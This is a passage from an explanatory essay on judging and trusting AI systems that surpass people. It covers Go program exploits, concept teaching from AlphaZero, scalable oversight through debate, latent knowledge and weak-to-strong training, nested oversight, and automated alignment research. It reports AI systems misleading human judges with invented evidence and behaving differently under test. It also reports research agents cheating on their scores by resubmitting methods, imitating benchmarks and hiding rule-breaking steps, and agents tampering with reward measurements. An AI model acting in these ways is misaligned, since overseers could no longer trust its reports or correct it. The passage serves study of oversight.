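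The problem may still exist. In August 2026 Ke Jie, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", according to a report on the Chinese news site ifeng. His remark fits the earlier results, though it isn't evidence from a controlled test.

KataGo's record in ordinary games is still good evidence of how it will play in other ordinary games, but it reveals little about positions that good players never reach. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited KataGo's flaw during three years of public use. They found it by training a program to look for flaws. This suggests that a system that has survived a serious search for its errors deserves more trust than one that has only been widely used. Even so, such a search can miss errors, since KataGo's repaired versions withstood the old attacks but lost to new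 ones.

### When a system can recognise a check

The track-record argument also assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. KataGo showed no sign of behaving differently, and its mistakes came from unfamiliar positions.

Other machines have failed in this way. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly during the tests but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. They would have kept passing more tests of the same kind. A language model could behave differently under test without anyone programming it to, if it can detect from a question's wording that someone will check the answer. It might also encode an answer internally but not output it.

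One remedy is to choose which answers to check after the system has given them. If it answers 100,000 questions and people then pick 1,000 at random to check, it can't behave well only on those 1,000. The checker in the sum-check protocol keeps its random choices secret for the same reason. Random selection also makes the checked questions representative of the rest. But this method works only if people could check any of the 100,000 answers with enough effort, because otherwise the hardest questions drop out of the sample.

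People can save an AI system's answers to questions they can't check yet and check them later. If a system predicts the results of 1,000 measurements that nobody can make until 2030, then by the end of that year it could have a record on questions that were uncheckable when it answered them. That would be much better evidence about its other long-range predictions than a record on textbook problems. People can't build such a record for claims they could never check. To trust those claims, they have to rely on the system's performance on the most similar questions they can check, and on an argument that those questions are similar enough.

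### Science as interpretation

In Chiang's (2000) short story *Catching crumbs from the table*, published in *Nature*, ordinary people have to take nearly all new science on trust. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that hasn't received a report of original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, now do all the research. They share their findings by digital transfer from brain to brain, which ordinary people can't use. Human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers.

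Human scientists have turned to interpretation. Some decipher the translated papers. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the principles behind them, or try to determine from a distance what a giant collider under the Gobi Desert is doing. Critics compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were already available. The editorial argues that interpretation still adds to human knowledge, and that human researchers may notice uses that metahumans overlook. For example, metahumans might never think to look for a therapy that would let an adult gradually become one of them.

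The story doesn't settle whether McGinn or Deutsch is right. People in it can't follow metahuman science, but they also lack the technology through which metahumans share it, and such a therapy would let them follow it. They can also still check some of it. Experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's reading of some ten-year-old genetics papers, which tests the reading and, to some extent, the science.

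The metahumans are also a more favorable case than people can count on. They don't compete with ordinary people, and the editorial presumes that their translations are "not entirely inaccurate". Readers have few ways to check this, because even some of their instruments come from the metahumans. Researchers study the collider with a portable neutrino detector that metahumans designed, and they don't know how it works.

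## Teaching people what a machine has learned

In Chiang's story, nobody teaches ordinary people what the metahumans know, but researchers have tried to teach people what AlphaZero has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas that people lack and taught some of them to four grandmasters. The 2023 paper is a preprint, and the journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

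### What machines represent and what people know

Schut and colleagues use M for the concepts a machine represents and the abilities those concepts give it, and H for the same things in people. M and H overlap. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games.

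M − H is the knowledge that only the machine has, and Schut and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example. They also count new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas as part of M − H.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another chess network encode human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy falls to 50–65%. They describe those layers as drifting towards "alien representations", which suggests looking there for concepts that people don't already have. But the deeper layers may have just dropped information that the network no longer needs to choose a move.

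### Finding a concept in a list of numbers

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, called activations. Layer 19, where the team found many of the concepts, has 16,384 activations. The team represents a concept as a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

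To find concepts that nobody has named, the team used AlphaZero's search. For a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. If the preferred line pursues some idea, the score for that idea should be higher along the preferred line than along a rejected one. The team therefore looked for weights that

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every step *t*

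Here *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and the rejected line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping that sum small pushes most weights to zero, which makes the concept *sparse*. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to require a gap between the two scores.)

With only three activations, for example, the preferred line's values minus the rejected line's might be 0, 2 and −3 in one comparison and 1, 2 and 4 in another. Only the second activation is clearly higher both times, so the calculation gives it all the weight. The problem is *convex*, meaning that a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so standard software can solve it reliably.

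The team wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, so they compared two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, and used positions from its games where the two versions chose different moves.

### Testing whether a concept is useful and new

Most lists of weights found this way are useless or apply to only one position. Before involving any people, the team tested whether each concept could help another network. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to copy the final version's choices in some of these positions and tested it on the others.

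Students that practised on a concept's examples improved faster on that concept than students that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the first group reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The team then compared each remaining concept with human games. They fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main patterns of activation from each collection. The novelty score is

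(error when rebuilding *v* from *k* human patterns) − (error when rebuilding *v* from *k* AlphaZero patterns)

A concept passed only if this was positive for every *k* they tried. That removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

The novelty test is limited evidence that the concepts were new to people. It measures what occurs in grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea that players understand but avoid could count as new. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably makes them easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's patterns. A better test of novelty was whether grandmasters could already find the moves.

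### Four grandmasters

The four players were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

In one of the puzzles, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1, on White's back row, to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to prepare, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

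Another puzzle shows more clearly why a strange move can work. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The detour gives Black an extra pawn move, but that move weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6.

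All four players did better on the final puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, about seven times their standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the changes vary so much that the standard error must be at least 0.3, and the gain is less than three times that. The gain is probably not just luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

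The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on random positions, as some of the student networks did. The players may simply have learned to look for odd, quiet moves rather than learning the concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. A simple way to check would be to teach a player one concept and then test them on another.

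An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who found an equally good alternative got no credit. In chess, researchers could deal with this by having another strong program evaluate the players' moves. Chess also makes the teaching easier, because a grandmaster can find out why a surprising move is good by working through the replies, whereas a doctor has no comparable way to explore a surprising diagnosis.

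It is also hard to say what the players learned. Schut and colleagues admit that the link between two puzzles for the same concept, one of them the bishop detour, may not be immediately clear. The player who studied that concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. That player may have understood the idea only in part, well enough to reuse it but not to explain it.

Other researchers can't repeat the study exactly because Google DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's code or games. Nobody seems to have published a replication, but researchers could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design.

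### What Go professionals learned

Go professionals, a much larger group, had no such lessons and studied the programs' moves for themselves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* scores each of their moves by comparing it with the move KataGo would have made. If KataGo gives its own choice a 55% chance of winning and the player's choice 52%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. Scores changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply.

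The study counts a move as novel if it is the first in its game to create a sequence of moves not found in any earlier recorded game. Before superhuman programs appeared, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09.

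A memorised move helps only in a position the player has seen before, while an idea also helps in unfamiliar ones. The study uses this difference, among others, to test whether players had just memorised the programs' moves:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left every recorded sequence, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50.
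- Players responded better even when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred moves.
- Adding 600,000 AI moves to the historical records, as if they had come first, barely reduced the rise in novelty.

The improvement after move 20 is the most convincing of these results, because nobody can memorise answers to positions that have never occurred. The first result is less convincing, since a player could have memorised a move that another program often plays. Memorisation can't easily explain all the results, so professionals probably absorbed some general ideas.

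The study doesn't establish whether the programs caused the improvement, because there is no group of professionals without access to them for comparison. It also doesn't establish whether novelty was the reason for the improvement. The scoring shares a weakness with the chess study. Because KataGo does the scoring, a player who learned its evaluations would score higher even where those evaluations were wrong. KataGo's known flaws rarely come up in professional games, so this probably matters little here.

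### Reading models trained on nature

Models of DNA or medical scans don't produce lines of play that an expert can follow, so researchers often study them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to convert a model's activations into a list of numbers that are mostly zero, and to reconstruct the activations from that list. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and researchers hope it corresponds to one recognisable thing.

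Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and the Arc Institute applied such methods to Evo 2. One feature responded to prophages, which are viral DNA in the genomes of bacteria, although nobody had trained Evo 2 to detect them. *LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark for DNA models, found that this feature identified prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. The feature scored 0.636 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2 for the task. Biologists already knew about prophages, so this concept lies in the overlap of M and H.

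A feature can also point to something people hadn't expected. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes work on Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on DNA and its chemical markings. Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to the chemical markings, but the model's predictions depended mostly on nine features that correlated strongly with the fragments' length.

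Goodfire tested this by building a much simpler classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length. The researchers developed it on 81 people and tested it on 25 others from a separate study. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, the classifier scores the person with the disease higher about 78% of the time. For classifiers that used only the chemical markings, or only estimates of which cells the DNA came from, the figure was about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

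With 25 test subjects, it is premature to call this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model, as Goodfire's *Life Sciences* does. The 95% confidence interval for the 78% runs from 56% to 95%, and the interval for the chemical markings overlaps it. Goodfire also points out that fragment length might reflect data collection rather than the disease, for example if patients' blood had waited longer in the tube than other people's. The work did produce a claim simple enough for other laboratories to test without Pleiades.

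*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, looked for early signs of many diseases. The researchers extracted 4,285 features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results, and compared each feature with 141 diseases that patients might develop one to four years later. Of these 604,185 comparisons, about 30,000 would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The researchers therefore divided 5% by the number of comparisons and accepted only results with a probability below about 1 in 12 million. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features.

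Many of the associations were already known, such as the link between cirrhosis and later liver cancer, which gives some confidence in the method. Between 55% and 74% of the associations tested held up in three other groups of patients. Nearly half of the high-risk features from scans were things that radiologists didn't consistently mention in their reports, so some may be signs that doctors overlook. But an association doesn't show that a feature helps cause a disease, and the diagnoses came from hospital billing codes, which contain errors.

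The general problem, according to *From Observation to Insight* (2026), is that interpretability research is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". For example, biologists hoped that models of single cells would show which genes control which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) finds that attention, the part of the network it examined, mostly reflects which genes are active at the same time. That doesn't establish that one gene controls another, because a third may control both. A different method did better on one of these models, scGPT. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting a compact algorithm for how blood cells develop, which researchers can use without the original model.

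### Models as teachers

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can answer a grandmaster's questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that models should actively teach people what they have learned. The model would keep track of what a student knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations over a long conversation. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk, which might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, design puzzles slightly beyond the player's level, and answer questions about them.

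Kim and colleagues propose testing the student on new examples. If the student has learned the model's notion of a certain kind of chess position, they should predict correctly which new positions the model would put in that category. Where the model can't supply the answers, researchers could measure whether the student gets better at the task, for instance by tracking a player's chess rating.

The proposal works only if the model can and will explain itself. Kim and colleagues concede that it may not suit a model that deceives people. They suggest questioning such a model while altering its internal workings, because a false explanation would then have to fit what the researchers observe. This helps only as far as the researchers can interpret those observations.

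Even an honest model may not be able to explain its choices. Kim and colleagues compare such a model to native speakers, who form correct sentences but often can't state the rules they follow. If asked for a reason, the model might produce one that is plausible and easy to learn but wrong. The grandmasters faced less of this risk because AlphaZero gave them only moves and continuations, which they could check.

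The choice of test can therefore determine whether anyone notices that a machine has taught a student a mistake. Suppose KataGo could explain to a student how it evaluates large rings of stones, the positions in which attackers beat it. A student who learned its mistake perfectly would get full marks on a quiz about predicting KataGo's evaluations, and only playing out the positions would reveal that those evaluations were wrong.

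## Judging work that is better than the judge

A student who had picked up mistakes from KataGo could discover them by playing, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Much work has no such test. No program can tell whether a plan for a city's water supply is sound or a research proposal deserves a year's funding, so a person has to read the document and decide. If an AI system wrote the document and knows more than the reader, the reader may approve something that only looks right. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

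### Training on approval

The problem can get worse if the system learns from the judge's verdicts. Many chatbots are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This favours correct answers only as far as the raters can recognise them.

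In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes people worse at judging. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, given the passage and the model's argument for one answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code.

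Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on users' general preferences between chatbots and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their judges, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
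|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that were correct barely rose. When training used the specialised reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. It also argued consistently for its answer, whereas the original model sometimes switched to defending the other answer partway through. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a judge wrote but failed most of the official ones.

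Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

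They then gave both networks the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy now rose along with its reward. When they cut the passages again in the new setup, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain that pattern. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges.

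Wen and colleagues replied that real judges don't have time to check long articles either, and that cutting text is common in training. The first point is a fair reason for the reward model to lack the passage, but not for the model under training to lack it too. The experiment on the questions is therefore evidence that approval can teach a model to bluff when it can't know the answer, but it is little evidence about a model that does know. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and note that systems trained on feedback from their own users have learned to mislead people.

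### What a system knows and what it reports

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which an AI system knows something that people don't. The system operates a vault that guards a diamond, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. People can check on the diamond only through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the footage would look fine. To operate the vault well, the system needs an internal model of what is happening inside it, and that model may represent the diamond as gone. Information that a network has but doesn't output is called *latent knowledge*.

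To address this, people could train an extra part of the network, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they are sure of the right answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. One puts the system's own information into words, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads the person, and the training examples include no such cases.

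Researchers could stage some thefts themselves and label those examples correctly. This would rule out a reporter that imitates a person who sees only the footage, but not one that imitates the researchers, who have extra sensors and inside information. That reporter would still answer wrongly if a thief fooled the researchers too.

Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translator, such as a penalty on complicated reporters. That penalty could backfire, because the system's internal model may be so unlike human concepts that translating it is more complicated than predicting what a person would think. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, but for each proposal they found a conceivable case in which it would fail. This doesn't mean that the proposals would usually fail.

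Another approach is to bypass the reporter and look for the knowledge in the network's activations. Earlier researchers had trained a simple detector, called a probe, that almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately taught to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, and it did little better than chance. The probe may have missed what the model knew, or the model may not have known that its programs were wrong.

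### Two debaters and a judge

A judge can reward one AI system for objecting to another's answer, rather than rely on a system to admit its own errors. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. They take turns making short statements, and a person picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, as in self-play. The researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

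Suppose a debater falsely claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,000. When its opponent objects, the debater must give a total for each half of the pile. Those totals must add up to £50,000, so at least one of them is false. The opponent points to a false one, and the debater must split that half the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single receipt, and the judge looks at it. The judge has checked ten small additions and one receipt instead of adding up all 1,024.

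Debate resembles the sum-check protocol, in that one lie forces another until the checker reaches something it can verify. The protocol uses random choices to expose the lie, while debate relies on the opponent. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, though a human judge might still misread the final piece of evidence.

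Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same collection of passages as Wen and colleagues, but only the debaters could read them. The judges saw the question, two possible answers and the debate. A tool marked the quotations that appeared in the passage, so the judges could spot invented ones. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

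Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, by having them produce several arguments and keep the ones that a model judge preferred, and the judges became more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' study, more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate, but those judges heard only one side. When both sides become more persuasive, the side arguing for the truth may gain more, since it has better evidence to quote.

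It is less clear that debate would help a judge who can see everything but isn't clever enough. Khan's debaters had an advantage mainly because they could read the passage and the judge couldn't. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate always worked better than a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed. Those tasks are closer to the situation that worries people, in which the evidence is available but only the AI system can see what follows from it.

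### Flaws that nobody can locate

The debate about receipts worked because the honest debater could add up each half and see which total was false. In *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe arguments that contain a mistake neither debater can find.

For example, take a number that is the product of two unknown 300-digit primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime. When challenged, the debater splits the claim in two: there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range, and there is none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that the number isn't prime, because fast tests can show this without finding the factors. One of the two claims must therefore be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. If it guesses, it may end up attacking a true claim, and it would have to guess correctly about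 a thousand times in a row to reach the factor. (Here the judge could simply run the fast test. Many questions have no such shortcut.)

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument with no visible flaw, because a correct argument can look just the same.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then has to argue that an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the factoring example, the estimator can say 50% for each half of the range. The prover doesn't know the factors either, so it can't reliably show that those estimates are wrong. It can therefore no longer win just because its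 opponent can't locate the flaw.

An honest debater can provably win under these rules with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences between probabilities. Many long arguments fail this stability condition. An argument with 100 independent steps is 90% likely to be right if each step is 99.9% likely, but only 37% likely if each step is 99% likely. An estimator would have to distinguish 99.9% from 99% to judge such an argument, so an honest prover needs an argument that is less sensitive to such small differences, which may not exist. The result is also purely theoretical, and systems trained to debate may fall well short of the ideal play it assumes.

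### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate is meant to improve the judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) instead tested whether a strong system could learn the right lesson from a poor judge. Nobody had a superhuman system to test, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

1. They trained the small model on a task with correct labels.
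2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
3. They trained the large model on those labels.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and a student that does as well as one trained on correct labels gets 1.

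A student can outperform its teacher for much the same reason that the chess models outplayed the amateurs they learned from. The student is a large model that probably already understands the task well from pretraining. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, the true rule fits most of the labels and is easier to learn than the rule plus a long list of exceptions. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, the student may learn that pattern.

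When GPT-4 was trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, it typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, much better than its teacher. Results were worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real oversight. There the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why even the good results may not carry over to superhuman systems. First, a superhuman system trained on so much human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it may easily learn to give the answer the teacher would give instead of the true one. GPT-4 probably could not predict GPT-2's mistakes as well. The bad reporter in the vault example fails in the same way. Second, people can do the tasks in the experiment, and the pretraining text contained many examples of people doing them. Knowledge that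 no person has would not appear in that text, and it might be harder to bring out with a few labels.

AI agents have since worked on the problem themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with a weaker one's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents working in parallel reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.97 on a chat dataset after a combined 800 hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000.

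The agents could improve the score because somebody had the correct labels needed to compute it. For a task that no person can mark, the ceiling and the PGR are both unknown. A method found using labels might still work on such a task, but nobody could use the PGR to confirm it.

### A chain of overseers

If a superhuman system is too far beyond people for them to check it directly, intermediate systems might help. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted model and checks the next. A failure at any step can make the later checks unreliable, because the next overseer may be a model that shouldn't have passed.

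*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how well this would work. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and rates both on an Elo scale, as in chess. In a simple version of the calculation, an overseer rated 400 points below the system wins about 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives the overseer a 24% chance at each step, but it has to win both, so nesting lowers its overall chance to about 6%.

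Now suppose that catching a bad system is easier than getting past the overseer, which gives the overseer a 400-point advantage. Oversight then succeeds 50% of the time with one big step, 58% with two steps and 52% with four. Nesting now helps up to a point, because more steps make each one safer but also add chances to fail. So the case for nested oversight depends on the overseer having a real advantage in the task.

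Engels and colleagues measured how language models of different strengths did in four such games. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about hidden identities), 10.0% in finding backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fall further for stronger systems. These are simplified games with models from 2025 or earlier, and real overseers could combine several methods or get a second chance, but a method that fails about half the time in its best game is still far from being a safeguard.

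### AI systems as safety researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. A program can score some of this work, but somebody has to judge the rest. Studies from 2026 suggest that AI systems are much better at the work a program can score.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The score combined several benchmarks, and a method that had no effect on at least one of them got zero overall.

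The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They did worst on sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's false belief, and best on specification gaming. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the human ideas on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap (82% in the paper) and people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favors the agents. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of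 roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. The result still matters in practice because the agents cost about $4 an hour and can make the 150 attempts.

The agents sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which Chen and colleagues excluded, but the monitors may have missed others. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a related problem that a group at Arcadia Impact found. Each of the group's automated research runs produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened.

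Some safety questions are hard to turn into a score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

### AI systems as judges of research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make that sort of decision. Ten safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. People also find proposals hard to judge. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers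 agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time on those pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others scored between 41% and about 55%, which is consistent with guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. But general ability doesn't seem to be enough for this task, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

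The labels record which proposals researchers preferred, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. A model could therefore disagree with the researchers because it had better judgment, though that is probably not the explanation here. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals, which has nothing to do with their merit, could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was responding to, though the instructions warned against this. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had made a serious effort, since the researchers apparently spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

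Models do much better when experimental results are used to score their judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and had them choose experiments, which a separate agent then carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing for its experiments. The scoring may not be the only reason for the difference from *TASTE*. Choosing the next experiment is a different skill from judging a whole proposal, and in *TasteVal* a model also sees each experiment's result before choosing another.

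Developers who hand safety research to AI systems will eventually have to combine many results into one judgment about whether the next system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this judgment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The agents share training data and often parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share blind spots too. The agents can therefore agree with one another and still be wrong, and another study adds little if it relies on the same mistaken assumption.

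## Rewards taken from the world and the goals they teach

Debate and nested oversight are meant to help people judge an AI system's work. Silver and Sutton propose a plan that would leave people less to judge. An agent would get most of its reward from measurements of the effects of its actions, and users would only adjust which measurements count. Their critics expect such an agent to learn to change the measurements in whatever way earns reward, regardless of how that affects the people who chose them.

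### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing one fixed signal couldn't be steered towards whatever its user wants, so they propose a reward function that combines many signals according to the user's goal. The function could be a neural network. Users report how satisfied they are, and their feedback gradually changes how the signals are combined.

They describe this as optimisation at two levels but give no formula. In the simplest version, the reward at time *t* is a weighted sum of *m* signals:

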